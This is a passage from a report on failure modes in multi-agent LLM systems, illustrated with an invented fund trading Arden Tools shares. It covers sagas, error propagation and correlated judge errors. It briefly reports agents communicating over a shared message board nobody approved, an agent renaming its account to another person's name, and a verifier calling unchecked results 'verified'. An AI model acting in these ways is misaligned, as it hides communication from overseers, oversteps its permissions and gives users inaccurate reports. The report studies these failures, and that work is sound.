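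The project took about 2,000 sessions over two weeks, cost just under $20,000 and produced 100,000 lines of code. The compiler could build a working Linux kernel, although it relied on GCC for one part of the start-up code on ordinary PCs. Towards the end, new features and fixes often broke things that had worked. Carlini doesn't report how a smaller team would have done, so we can't tell how much time using sixteen agents saved.

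Cursor's later results suggest that better coordination can reduce merge problems. The company had an old and a new version of its system rebuild SQLite, a widely used database program, from its documentation. According to The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding*, merge conflicts slowed the old version, while every configuration of the new one passed the whole test suite. SQLite is unusually well specified, though, and Lin admits in *Agent swarms and the new model economics* that the company's earlier attempt at a web browser fell far short of polished software.

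Isolation between parallel agents can also fail. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report for the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes an incident in which OpenAI's agents used a shared message board that nobody had approved.

### A single writer

Another remedy is to let only one agent or program change the shared data. A and B send their purchases to an account program, which handles one request at a time. It accepts A's $70,000 purchase and rejects B's because only $30,000 remains. Lost updates can't occur, because nothing else writes to the balance. The program must still check each request against the current balance, since B may have decided on its purchase before A's went through.

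Cognition's practice of having only one agent write the code follows the same principle. But passing every change through a language model is slow. Cursor tried an *integrator*, an agent that checked and merged everyone's work, and removed it because hundreds of workers were queuing for one agent. At its peak, Cursor's system saved about 1,000 sets of changes an hour. An agent that took a minute over each could have handled only 60 an hour. An ordinary program can check a cash balance much faster, so a fund can have a single writer for its cash without noticeably delaying its agents.

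Cursor also stopped requiring every change to be completely correct. Under that rule, one small error could hold up the whole system, and many agents would try to fix it at the same time and get in one another's way. Lin reports that tolerating a few errors was faster, provided that an agent cleans up a copy of the code before release. The fund could treat its research notes this way but not its cash, because a purchase takes effect immediately, with no later release at which to correct it.

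### Undoing part of a transaction

Once a failure has happened, the remaining remedy is a *compensating action*, which reverses the effect of an earlier action as far as possible. To repair the $40,000 overdraft, the fund could sell some of the shares it has just bought. If their price has fallen by 2%, the shares that cost $40,000 will bring in only $39,200, and the account will still be overdrawn by $800.

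Chang and Geng (2025), in *SagaLLM*, apply this idea to systems of language-model agents. In their example, separate agents book a flight and a hotel for a trip. Both bookings are correct when made, but the airline later cancels the flight. No agent connects the two bookings, so the hotel reservation stays active and the traveller may have to pay for it.

SagaLLM uses the *saga*, a method that Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem published in 1987. A saga divides a long transaction into steps *T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ₙ and gives each a compensating action *C*₁, *C*₂, …, *C*ₙ. If step *j* fails, the system carries out *C*ⱼ₋₁, …, *C*₁, in that order. For a trip to Berlin and Cologne, the steps are the flight out, the Berlin hotel, the train, the Cologne hotel and the flight home. If the Cologne hotel is full, the system cancels the train, then the Berlin hotel, then the flight out. SagaLLM also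 records which bookings depend on which others, so it can work out what a change affects.

The main alternative is a *two-phase commit*. Every participant first guarantees that it can complete its step, and none proceeds until all have given that guarantee. This prevents half-finished bookings, but it needs more coordination and can leave participants waiting if one doesn't respond. Both the airline and the hotel must also support it.

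A saga makes each step final as soon as it completes, so other agents can see and use the intermediate results. Suppose agent A sells $50,000 of shares to pay for another investment, and agent B spends the proceeds before A's purchase goes through. If the purchase fails, A can't buy back its shares, because the cash is gone. To prevent this, the fund would also need to reserve the proceeds for A.

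Chang and Geng use the hotel case as an illustration and didn't test it. In their experiments, from March 2025, they had four language models plan a Thanksgiving dinner and the journeys to a wedding, then revise the plans after a disruption. In the wedding problem, traffic near the airport slowed at 1:00 p.m. DeepSeek R1's new plan had a driver set off for the airport after 1:00, although he had already arrived there at 12:40 under the original plan. SagaLLM is meant to prevent such mistakes by keeping a permanent log of completed actions outside the model. Chang and Geng state that only SagaLLM handled the traffic correctly, but they also describe GPT-o1's revised schedule as feasible. They compare individual schedules and give no success rates, so there is little evidence of how much the method helps.

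Restoring an agent to an earlier state doesn't remove the need for compensation, because the agent's changes to shared systems remain. Wang and colleagues describe a test in a simulated company where an agent needed information from a colleague called Alex Turner. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and spent 81 turns waiting for a reply. Resetting the agent would have cleared its mistaken belief that it had asked the right person, but the account would have kept the wrong name. None of the 95 failed runs they analysed in detail changed a shared or outside system, so their study doesn't show how often such effects remain after a reset.

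The order of the steps matters because some actions are expensive or impossible to reverse. The fund should reserve the cash, get the risk agent's approval and confirm that the broker will accept a bet against the rival before it buys any Arden shares. If one of those checks fails, the fund only has to release the cash.

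## How misunderstandings and errors pass between agents

Software can keep a shared cash balance correct, but it can't check most of what agents tell one another in ordinary language. An agent that has read a filing correctly may still describe it in a way that misleads another agent. The second agent may then pass the mistake on to agents that never saw the filing.

### What a single message can lose

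Suppose the invented fund's filings agent reads Arden Tools' accounts correctly, then sends a portfolio agent a report on the company's debts. The table shows five ways the portfolio agent can still get the wrong idea.

| Problem | What the filings agent knows | What it writes | What the portfolio agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| The summary drops a condition | Arden must repay $40 million by the end of 2027, or $100 million if it loses a court case | "Arden must repay $40 million by the end of 2027" | Ignores the court case |
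| A word has two meanings | Arden owes $412 million and has $112 million in cash | "Debt is $300 million" | Subtracts the cash a second time |
| The uncertainty disappears | A guarantee is probably worth about $25 million, but the note is unclear | "There is a guarantee of $25 million" | Treats an estimate as a reported figure |
| The agent withholds a fact | Arden has changed its auditor | Nothing, because the brief asked only about debt | Never learns of the change |
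| Nobody asks a question | The figures are for 30 June | A list of debts without a date | Assumes that the list includes a loan from July |

Reid and colleagues give a simpler example of ambiguity. If one agent tells another to "set the counter", the second may choose the wrong counter or the wrong value. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025), a survey, attributes much of this ambiguity to the use of natural language. It adds that agents can lose information when they receive too much at once, and that a message can go to the wrong agent.

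Summaries can easily lose uncertainty because they read better without it. Wang and colleagues warn that a summary can turn "not checked" into "verified". In one of the failed runs they studied, a verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

A fixed message format would prevent some of these problems. The filings agent could be required to state each figure's definition, date, page number and status, such as "read", "calculated" or "estimated", and a program could reject any message with an empty field. That would help with the cash, the guarantee and the missing date, but not with the auditor, because a format has no field for a fact that nobody expected.

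Agents also sometimes get the format of a message wrong. *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) quotes a developer whose first agent occasionally sent the others malformed messages. Only 2.6% of the issues the study classified fell under communication. That may understate the problem, because a misunderstanding may not cause a visible error for developers to report, as a malformed message tends to.

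### What two agents lose by talking

In *The Collaboration Tax*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much worse two agents do than one when the two have to exchange information. They used 32 kinds of puzzle, grouped as spatial (such as finding a route through a maze), relational (such as answering questions about a family tree) and constraint (such as fitting meetings around people's availability).

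The researchers split each puzzle between two copies of the same model, so that neither copy could find the answer from its own part. In a maze, for example, each copy saw about half the squares. The copies sent each other messages until one declared the puzzle finished or they reached 50 exchanges. A program then scored the answer from 0 to 1, with partial credit.

For comparison, a single agent received the whole puzzle and had one chance to revise its answer. The collaboration tax is the difference between the two scores:

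tax = single agent's score − pair's score

Sun and colleagues tested eleven models, running each puzzle 50 times in each arrangement. On average, the pairs scored 28% lower than the single agent.

| Puzzles | One agent, whole puzzle | One agent, two separate parts | Two agents, one part each | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 0.748 | 0.699 | 0.426 | 44% |
| Relational | 0.897 | 0.869 | 0.697 | 24% |
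| Constraint | 0.867 | 0.841 | 0.738 | 15% |

(The last column averages the percentage losses for individual models and puzzles, so it differs slightly from the loss in the average scores.)

The third column is a control in which one agent received both parts, in the same form as the pair did, and had to combine them alone. It scored almost as well as an agent with the whole puzzle, so combining the parts was not very hard. Between 80% and 86% of the loss appeared only when two agents had to combine the parts by talking.

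The loss also depended heavily on the model. The weakest models lost about half their score. GPT-5 averaged 0.994 alone and 0.932 with a copy of itself, a loss of 6%. On the constraint puzzles, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did slightly better in pairs than alone. A fund that uses strong models should therefore expect scores to fall by less than 28% on puzzles like these.

Sun and colleagues identified four things that successful pairs usually did and failed pairs often didn't.

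- **They based their claims on something one of them had seen.** In one failed run, an agent swapped the rows and columns of a street map, so it listed walls in the wrong places. Its partner couldn't see any walls and didn't question the list, and the two agreed on a route around walls that weren't there.
- **They asked each other questions.** In a logic puzzle, two agents had six clues each. They announced clues one at a time for seven turns without asking for anything, and got one of the 12 entries right.
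- **They wrote down the combined facts before answering.** Two agents in a maze agreed on the first move and ended the conversation after four messages, without ever describing the whole maze.
- **They recalculated the answer before accepting it.** In another maze, an agent drew a combined map that showed a wall on one square. In the same message it proposed a route across that square, stated that the square was open and declared the puzzle finished. Its partner never had a chance to point out the contradiction.

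At least two of these steps were missing in 67% of the failed runs. No step was missing in 13%, so the list doesn't account for every failure. A language model judged whether each step was present. Its judgements agreed fairly well with those of four human experts on a sample of 100 runs, though less well for recalculation than for the other steps.

To test whether the missing steps caused the failures, Sun and colleagues added four rules to the agents' instructions. Each agent had to give the source of every figure, ask a specific question early on, list the combined facts before proposing an answer, and wait for its partner to recalculate the answer before finishing. Together, the rules recovered 38% of the loss, plus or minus 14 points. Removing only the recalculation rule reduced the recovery to 10%. Removing only the rule on combining facts reduced it to 36%, so that rule seems to have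 added little.

The exact benefit is uncertain, because the paper gives the rise in the pairs' average score as 0.079 in one place and 0.037 in another. The pairs in the second comparison averaged only 0.402 without the rules, well below the average for all eleven models, so the test probably relied on weaker models. Still, the rules take little effort to try. For the fund, the first rule to add would be that a portfolio agent must recalculate any figure its decision depends on.

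The researchers also paired strong models with a weak one. Two copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.869, and two copies of the much weaker GPT-4.1 nano averaged 0.352. A pair with one of each averaged 0.73, so the stronger agent made up for much of its partner's weakness.

The experiment covers only pairs of agents working on artificial puzzles. It measures the drawbacks of dividing a task but none of the benefits, since one agent could easily solve each puzzle and the pair gained nothing by working in parallel. Its results apply best to work that agents have to do jointly, such as agreeing on one valuation, and less well to work in which two agents look up separate facts.

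### Whether agents track what others know

An agent may fail to ask a question because it doesn't realise that another agent has the answer. It may also leave out a fact because it assumes that everybody knows it. Ishfaq and Melo built ToMAS to turn real failures of this kind into test questions. (The name refers to theory of mind, the ability to work out what others know or believe.)

They started with failed runs that the MAST researchers had labelled as misalignment between agents. They kept a run only if it was clear what one agent knew or needed, a second agent had acted without taking this into account, and the trace showed what the second agent should have done. In one such run, a supervisor agent was working with account passwords, but the agent that operated Spotify needed an access token.

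Ishfaq and Melo examined 242 runs, of which only 39 (16%) qualified. That share varied too much between systems to serve as an estimate of how often agents misjudge one another. It was 28 out of 53 for one system running on GPT-4o and none out of 86 for the same system running on CodeLlama. Many of the other runs had failed for reasons unrelated to a partner's knowledge. They then trained a small model on the 39 questions, but it barely changed and passed the same two of 28 test questions as before, so ToMAS provides some useful examples but no evidence that training helps.

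Ishfaq and Melo cite earlier research on how well models track what a partner knows and believes. In one set of tests, models scored above 80% on understanding the situation they shared with a partner, but below 40% on questions about what the partner knew. In another, some models could correctly state a partner's beliefs but scored 0% on the hardest tasks that required acting on them. These tests used games and simulated households, so the percentages may not carry over to office work.

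The list of outputs and dependencies shows that the value of a share depends on the debt table, so software can use that list to send every change in the table to both portfolio agents. The fund should not rely on its agents to work out which of them need to know about a change.

### From a misread figure to an order

Suppose instead that the filings agent misreads the accounts. Arden's report shows debts of $412 million in this year's column and $142 million in last year's. The agent copies from the wrong column and reports $142 million, citing the correct page. It checks the figure against the balance sheet, but again reads last year's column, so the two figures match.

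The orchestrator combines the reports and writes that Arden has "little debt". Another agent can check a figure of $142 million against the accounts, but "little debt" is much harder to check. The orchestrator also passes on the figure itself, and a portfolio agent uses it to value the shares. It estimates that the whole business is worth $1,312 million, subtracts the debt and divides the rest among 10 million shares:

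- with the wrong debt, (1,312 − 142) ÷ 10 = $117 a share
- with the right debt, (1,312 − 412) ÷ 10 = $90 a share

The shares cost $100 each, so the portfolio agent proposes to buy $5 million of them. The risk agent confirms that the fund has the cash and that the purchase is below the 10% limit on any one company. Neither check involves Arden's debt. The execution agent then buys 50,000 shares, each for $10 more than it is worth, so the fund overpays by $500,000.

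Meanwhile, the second portfolio agent has read the same summary. It compares Arden with a rival toolmaker, concludes that the rival has too much debt and sells the fund's shares in it. One misread column has led to two bad trades. If the orchestrator later asks the portfolio agents about Arden, both will say that its debt is low, which may look like independent confirmation.

In the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues analysed, the first error typically entered less than a fifth of the way through, and agents typically reused it at five recorded steps before the failure became visible. Often, one agent formed a mistaken belief and sent it to another, which then acted on it.

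Agents could often have stopped the error. In 68 of the runs (72%), the trace contained evidence of it before the run failed, but in 60 of those no agent acted on the evidence. Usually no agent mentioned it, though in 19 runs one acknowledged it and carried on. Even when agents changed their plans, they tended to keep the belief that had caused the problem, so it came back in another form.

A language model produced these figures by reading the traces, and no human checked its judgements about evidence. The sample also contains only failed runs. Agents may often act on contrary evidence and rescue the task, but the sample would exclude those runs. The study therefore shows that many failures were avoidable, but it does not measure how good agents are at avoiding them.

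### When errors multiply and when they die out

A simple model shows what determines how far an error spreads. Suppose that an agent holding an error sends it to *k* other agents. Each recipient accepts it with probability *a*, and the error escapes any check on the way with probability *e*. The average number of new errors that each error produces is

*R* = *k* × *a* × *e*

If each agent has four recipients, half of which would accept an error, and checks catch 40% of errors, then each error leads to *R* = 4 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.2 new ones on average. A single error would lead to 1.2 more in the first round and 1.44 in the second. After ten rounds there would be about 32 errors in all, including the original.

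If the checks catch 60%, *R* falls to 4 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8. Each round then produces fewer errors than the last, and the average total, including the original, is 1 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 5. A moderate improvement in checking is therefore enough to make an error die out when it would otherwise keep spreading.

The turning point in this example is a catch rate of 50%. If each agent had eight recipients, it would be 75%. The fund can also lower *R* by sending messages to fewer agents, but then correct information reaches fewer agents too. It can make recipients less likely to accept an error by having them recalculate important figures.

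An error can die out by luck even when *R* is above 1. When *R* is 1.2 and the four recipients respond independently, there is a 24% chance that none of them takes up the original error, and about a 60% chance that the error eventually dies out. A few test runs in which an error dies out are therefore poor evidence that the system is safe.

The model makes several assumptions that the fund's system won't fully meet. It assumes that all agents are alike and that there are always new agents for the error to reach. A system with nine agents can't contain 32 agents with the same error, although it could contain 32 documents that repeat it. The model also assumes that agents respond independently, but an agent that hears a claim from two colleagues may be more likely to believe it. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) report in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* that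 many failures emerged only after agents had first seen one another's answers. Finally, the model assumes that each error gets only one chance to spread, which is too optimistic if an agent repeats the error in every round.

### Spread in existing frameworks

In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use a more detailed model that allows for repetition. In experiments on six frameworks for building multi-agent systems, they also planted a single false claim and tracked which agents adopted it. They counted an agent as having adopted the claim if it stated or relied on it, even in different words.

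In the model, *s*ᵢ(*t*) is the probability that agent *i* holds the error in round *t*. In the next round it is

*s*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = (1 − δ) · *s*ᵢ(*t*) + (1 − *s*ᵢ(*t*)) · [1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − β · *s*ⱼ(*t*))]

The first part covers an agent that already holds the error and keeps it. In each round it has a probability δ of dropping the error, perhaps because it notices the mistake or somebody corrects it. The second part covers an agent that doesn't hold the error and picks it up from at least one of the agents *j* whose messages it reads. Each of those agents that holds the error has a probability β of passing it on. If β is 0.37 and two of those agents hold the error, the chance of picking it up in one round is 1 − 0.63², or 60%.

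While few agents hold the error, it grows if

β · ρ > δ

where ρ measures how strongly the agents connect to one another. (It is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix that records who reads whose messages.) In a group of *n* agents who all read one another's messages, ρ is *n* − 1. The ratio βρ ÷ δ plays a similar role to *R*. An error lasts 1 ÷ δ rounds on average, so a small δ gives it many chances to spread.

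Xie and colleagues chose the values of β and δ that best matched the spread they observed.

| Topology | Chance of passing on the error (β) | Chance of dropping it (δ) | Share of agents with the error at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centralised | 0.67 | 0.000 | 100% |
| Decentralised | 0.37 | 0.025 | 98% |
| Layered | 0.92 | 0.005 | 92% |
| Layered, with links within layers | 0.85 | 0.020 | 82% |

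The δ column is the most worrying because agents almost never dropped the planted claim once they had adopted it. This fits the unused evidence in Wang and colleagues' traces. They also calculate the effect of correction in a hypothetical run of 100 steps, where each step has a 3% chance of introducing an error and an uncorrected error has a 5% chance per step of ruining the run. The run survives about 10% of the time without correction, and about 60% of the time if each error has a 25% chance per step of being corrected.

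Because δ is so low, the growth condition is little help in choosing a topology. If the fund's four research agents all read one another's messages, ρ would be 3. With the decentralised values from the table, βρ would be 1.11, which is 44 times δ. Almost any group whose agents read one another's messages in a loop would meet the condition. A strictly one-way chain never meets it, however readily its agents accept errors, because its ρ is zero. Yet an error can still pass from the first agent to the last, as Arden's debt figure did.

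The model's curves closely follow the observed spread, but this is a weak test because Xie and colleagues chose the model's values to fit the same observations. The experiments also cover only what happens after an error has entered the system, so they don't show how often agents make such errors themselves.

As a defence, Xie and colleagues add a software layer that reads the messages between agents and records where each claim came from. It intervenes when a false claim starts to spread, without changing which agents can communicate. They report that it prevented the error from taking hold in at least 89% of runs.

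The fund could use part of this idea without the full system. If every figure kept a link to its source, software could detect that both portfolio agents had taken the figure for Arden's debt from the same report, and count the report as one source. When somebody corrected the figure, the software could also find the valuation and the two trades that depended on it.

### Which topology contains errors

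The evidence on central coordination seems contradictory. In Kim and colleagues' tests, centralised systems had a much lower error-amplification figure than independent ones, and an orchestrator can notice when two reports conflict. But in Xie and colleagues' experiments, the planted error reached every agent in the centralised system. A much larger study seems even worse for central control. According to a one-sentence summary in Wang and colleagues' background material, a flat topology kept 53% task success when messages failed, compared with about 3% for sequential and hierarchical ones.

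*When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 29,000 runs testing three designs on 100 tasks, which included using websites, fixing software and doing office work. The researchers deliberately dropped, delayed, shortened or altered messages, or replaced them with old ones.

- In the **sequential** design, a planner instructs a worker, the worker sends its evidence to a verifier, and the verifier reports to an agent that makes the decision.
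- In the **hierarchical** design, a supervisor instructs the worker, receives its evidence, checks it and decides.
- The **flat** design is the sequential one with an extra link, through which the worker also sends its evidence straight to the deciding agent.

Here, "flat" means a chain with a second route for the evidence, not a decentralised system. The researchers damaged only the copy of the evidence that went through the verifier, so the copy that took the second route was always intact.

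The choice of faults favoured the flat design. In the main experiment, five of the six kinds of fault affected the worker's final handover of evidence, the message that the flat design duplicates. The flat design succeeded about 67 percentage points more often than the other two designs when that message was lost, and about 42 points more often when it was altered. When an earlier message was lost instead, such as the worker's instructions, the three designs' success rates differed by less than 0.7 points.

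The sequential design has no central agent, but it did as badly as the centralised design, with 3.3% success compared with 3.2%. If the central agent were the main weakness, the sequential design should have done better. The study therefore only half supports the explanation that a central agent checks what the others send but is also a single point of failure. Both designs share the weakness that evidence can reach the deciding agent by only one route.

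Other results support this explanation. Zhou and colleagues tested ways of recovering lost evidence, which worked as long as one route was unaffected but failed when the fault reached every route. A second chance to obtain the information also helped. In website administration tasks, a tool result went missing in 110 of the runs examined that used the sequential or hierarchical design. The agents later received another table of data in 82 of these runs, and 74 of those succeeded. The other 28 runs all failed. *MAS-FIRE* (2026), another study that introduced faults on purpose, also found that designs in which agents can go back and repeat a step survived many faults that made one-way workflows fail.

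On some tasks, a run with the right answer still counted as a failure if it lacked the required evidence, so the 3% success rate doesn't mean that 97% of the answers were wrong. Every run in the comparison also had a fault. If such a fault affected only one run in 100, the difference between 53% and 3% would change the overall success rate by about half a percentage point.

The studies therefore conflict less than they seem to, because they cover different faults. A second copy of a message helps if the first gets lost, but both copies will be wrong if the worker misread its source. An orchestrator can notice a misread figure only if another report contradicts it.

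| Fault | Would a second copy of the worker's report help? | Would an orchestrator that compares reports help? | Would reading the source again help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The worker's report gets lost | Yes | Only if it notices the gap | Yes |
| The worker misreads its source | No | Only if another report disagrees | Usually |
| The orchestrator misstates a correct report | Yes, if the copy goes directly to the recipient | No | Yes, if the recipient does the reading |

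A missing message is often easier to deal with than an incomplete one, because the recipient is waiting for it. Zhou and colleagues counted a failure as silent if the run continued with no immediate sign of trouble. None of the failures from lost or late evidence at the final handover was silent, compared with 76% when the message was readable but lacked some of the evidence, and 26% when the message was altered. Wang and colleagues cite a similar result for faulty tools. Agents reported the problem 91% of the time when a tool returned an explicit error, but only 59% of the time when it returned a wrong value that looked plausible.

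The harm each fault did also depended on the task. In the flat design, altered evidence made 99.6% of the shopping tasks fail but only 3.1% of the software tasks. Incomplete evidence made 53% of the shopping tasks fail and all of the software tasks. A developer therefore can't assume that the most damaging fault in one system will be the most damaging in another.

In the fund, the filings agent could send its debt table directly to the portfolio agents as well as to the orchestrator, along with the number of debts and their total. A program could then detect whether part of the table was missing. To catch the misread column, the program would also have to compare the $142 million with Arden's debt for the right date in the accounts before the execution agent places the order.

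## Combining and checking the agents' results

The system then has to combine the agents' reports into a single result. A fact that one agent found can get lost at this step, and agreement among agents can make a mistake look well established.

### Five ways to combine results

Suppose the invented fund is assessing whether Arden Tools can repay its debts due in 2027. Only one agent has found a clause that lets Arden's bank demand early repayment. Two agents have reached opposite conclusions about whether orders are rising. No agent has read the transcript of the managers' call with analysts. The table shows how each way of combining results can hide these three facts.

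| Method | The correct minority finding | The contradiction | The missing part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joining the reports end to end | The clause is on page 40, where nobody notices it | Both claims about orders appear, far apart | The document is long and looks complete |
| Summarising them | The summary keeps the points that most reports share | "Orders are mixed" replaces two claims that can't both be true | Fluent text covers the gap |
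| Voting | Two agents outvote the one that found the clause | The losing claim disappears | The count leaves out agents that answered "not found" |
| Debate | The agent drops its objection | One side gives way without new evidence | The agents discuss only what they have read |
| Selection by the orchestrator | The orchestrator prefers a more confident report | It discards the report that conflicts with its choice | Any gap in the chosen report becomes a gap in the result |

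Joining and summarising suit a divided task. Voting needs several agents to answer the same question, and debate and selection usually do too. The fund might use these three methods for a few important judgements, such as whether Arden can repay.

Voting can discard correct answers. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models, and their majority answer was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but recognising the right answer is harder than including it among 15 answers. If each question had four options, 15 random guesses would include the right one 98.7% of the time.

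A simple safeguard is to build the combined result from the list of outputs the fund drew up before the work began. Each output gets a row for the answer, any dissenting answer, and the evidence for each. A program creates the rows, so a missing part shows up as a blank. The orchestrator may settle a disagreement only by naming the evidence that decides it.

### Failures of debate and moderation

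Pitre and colleagues provide the most detailed record of how groups of agents reach wrong answers. They ran 7,300 debates on eight question sets, covering subjects including finance, medicine, ethics, programming and general knowledge. Groups usually had three, five or seven agents. In most of the tests, each agent first answered alone and stated its confidence, then saw the others' answers and explanations and could revise its own. The debate ended when the agents agreed or after at most five rounds. If they still disagreed, a moderator picked the final answer. Some groups instead had a supervisor that asked follow-up questions and could decide the answer itself.

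Of these debates, 3,543 ended with a wrong answer, and 3,211 of those lasted more than one round. The researchers classified the failures in these 3,211 debates, using language models for most of the labelling. A debate could have several labels.

- **Premature consensus** occurred in 60% of the failed debates. The agents agreed before checking whether the answer was right.
- **Moderator or hierarchy failure** occurred in 43%. This label is broader than its name suggests. Its largest part, with 856 debates, is unstable coordination, in which the group drifts or keeps changing direction. Weak oversight between rounds accounted for 348.
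- **Failed aggregation or final selection**, a type of moderator failure, occurred in 219 debates, or 7%. Here the final step produced a wrong answer even though the agents had supplied better information.

The researchers also examined 500 debates that ended correctly. Reasoning errors occurred in 35% of both the failed and the successful debates, but moderator failures occurred in only 12% of the successful ones. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the model that labelled the failed debates was told they had failed, while the one that labelled the successful debates wasn't told the outcome.

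Debate did more good than harm on average. In the six sets of questions that didn't involve programming, about a third of the groups that started with a wrong majority ended with the right answer, while only 9% of those that started with a right majority ended with a wrong one. Ethics questions were the exception, where debate changed a right majority to a wrong one nearly four times as often as it did the reverse.

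Correct minorities usually lost, especially in larger groups. With three agents, a correct minority won in 7.9% of debates and lost in 11.4%. With seven, it won in 2.5% and lost in 17.7%. So when a minority was correct, its chance of winning fell from about 41% to 12%. Some of this drop is expected, because one agent among seven faces more opposition than one among three, and a large majority is usually right. But adding agents to a debate still gives little protection to the one that found the clause in Arden's loan.

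Letting the agents retrieve documents helped much more than adding agents or a supervisor. On two sets of questions that required several facts, retrieval cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4%. Increasing the number of agents from three to seven did not significantly change the overall failure rate. Adding a supervisor reduced the number of debates that went back and forth between answers, but not the number that ended with a wrong answer.

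These debates used open-weight models (models anyone can download), some small and none among the strongest of 2026. All the agents answered the same question, so the study is better evidence about debate than about combining the parts of a divided task. The labels seem fairly reliable, since they largely matched human annotators' labels on a sample of 200 failed debates.

### Why agreement can mislead

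Suppose five agents check a report, and each misses 10% of the errors. If they miss errors independently, the probability that all five miss a given error is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000.

If 30% of each agent's misses instead have a common cause, such as a faulty database that all five rely on, then all five agents miss the same 3% of errors. That is 3,000 times as many as before. The other misses are still independent, and they add only about two in a million. Fifty agents would also miss about 3%. This is a *common-cause failure*, and only an agent or program that doesn't share the cause can reduce it.

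A standard formula converts a number of correlated opinions into an equivalent number of independent ones:

effective number = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Here *n* is the number of agents and *r* is the average correlation between their errors. *r* is 0 if the agents' errors are unrelated and 1 if they always err on the same questions. Five opinions with a correlation of 0.6 count as 5 ÷ 3.4, or about 1.5, independent opinions. At that correlation, adding more agents cannot raise this above 1 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.7.

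The formula comes from the variance of an average. If each agent is wrong with probability *p*, the share of *n* independent agents that are wrong has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*. A correlation of *r* between the agents' errors multiplies this variance by 1 + (*n* − 1)*r*. The effective number is the number of independent agents that would give the same variance. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) points out that the variance never falls below *p*(1 − *p*)*r*, however many agents take part, and concludes that a system should examine the agents' reasoning and not just count their answers.

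The effective number is a rough guide to how much separate evidence a group of agents provides, but using it to calculate how often they all miss an error can give the wrong answer. In the example with the faulty database, *r* is about 0.28, so the five agents count as 2.4 independent ones. The calculation for 2.4 independent agents gives a chance of about 0.4% that they all miss an error, but the five agents all miss it 3% of the time. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, similarly warn that the effective number doesn't predict how accurate a majority vote will be.

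### How strongly models' errors are correlated

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind the scaling study, published the first large measurement in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another set of questions, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

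The 60% leaves out how often both models are wrong, so it is not a value of *r*. Newer studies do measure *r*, mostly by testing models as judges of other models' work, which is close to what a verifier does. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models decide whether one sentence follows from another. Hossain and colleagues asked models which of two responses was better. *SynthAVE* (2026) used a panel of judges to check labels for online shopping. None of the table's figures comes from investment work.

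| Study | Judges | Correlation (*r*) | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 models from 7 families | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 combinations of model and prompt | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 5 small open-weight models, each with 2 prompts | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |

The strong models in the last row each got 91% to 93% of the comparisons right, but they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Using models from three companies therefore provided less independence than the fund might expect. The correlation between strong and weak models was much lower, at 0.07. Adding five weak judges to six strong ones doubled the effective number of judges, from 1.9 to 3.8. But a majority vote of this mixed panel was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three strong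 models, because the weak judges were wrong too often for the added independence to help.

All nine of Kohli's judges were wrong on 5.1% of the questions in the main test. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on less than 0.1%. When all nine gave the same answer, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Statistical methods that give more weight to the better judges recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost because the judges' errors were correlated. The study probably overstates the problem somewhat. Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer and deliberately included many questions on which people disagreed, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings.

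Asking the same model again is worse still. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, had 28 models approve or reject factual claims, mathematical solutions, computer programs and answers to trick questions. The median correlation between repeated answers from one model was 1.00, so a majority of three such answers was hardly better than one. Between open-weight models from different families it was about 0.6. (They estimate the correlation between hidden scores behind the votes, which usually comes out higher than *r*.)

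Their model also gives the error rate that remains with infinitely many voters:

error floor = Φ(−Φ⁻¹(*p*) ÷ √ρ)

In this formula, *p* is one agent's accuracy, ρ is the correlation between the hidden scores, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If each agent is right 80% of the time and ρ is 0.6, the error rate falls from 20% with one agent to a floor of about 14% with an unlimited number of voters.

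Whether a panel is worth its cost is less clear. In Kohli's three main tests, the best single judge roughly matched the panel once and clearly beat it twice. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best panel of three beat the best single judge by 0.06 percentage points. Yet the panel in *SynthAVE* outperformed all its members, even though its 21 judges were equivalent to only 2.6 independent ones. Until a fund has a set of known answers, it can't identify its best judge, and a panel protects it from relying on a bad one.

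If the fund does use a panel, several copies of one model shouldn't be able to outvote the rest. *Hidden Clones* (2026), a paper on models that interpret images, proposes giving each model family one vote. Its analysis suggests that this helps when the families differ in size and each is usually right.

### Shared blind spots and conformity

The judges in these studies decided separately, so their shared errors came from what the models have in common. Agents that see one another's answers can also err together because some follow the others. Reid and colleagues call the first failure mode monoculture collapse and the second conformity bias.

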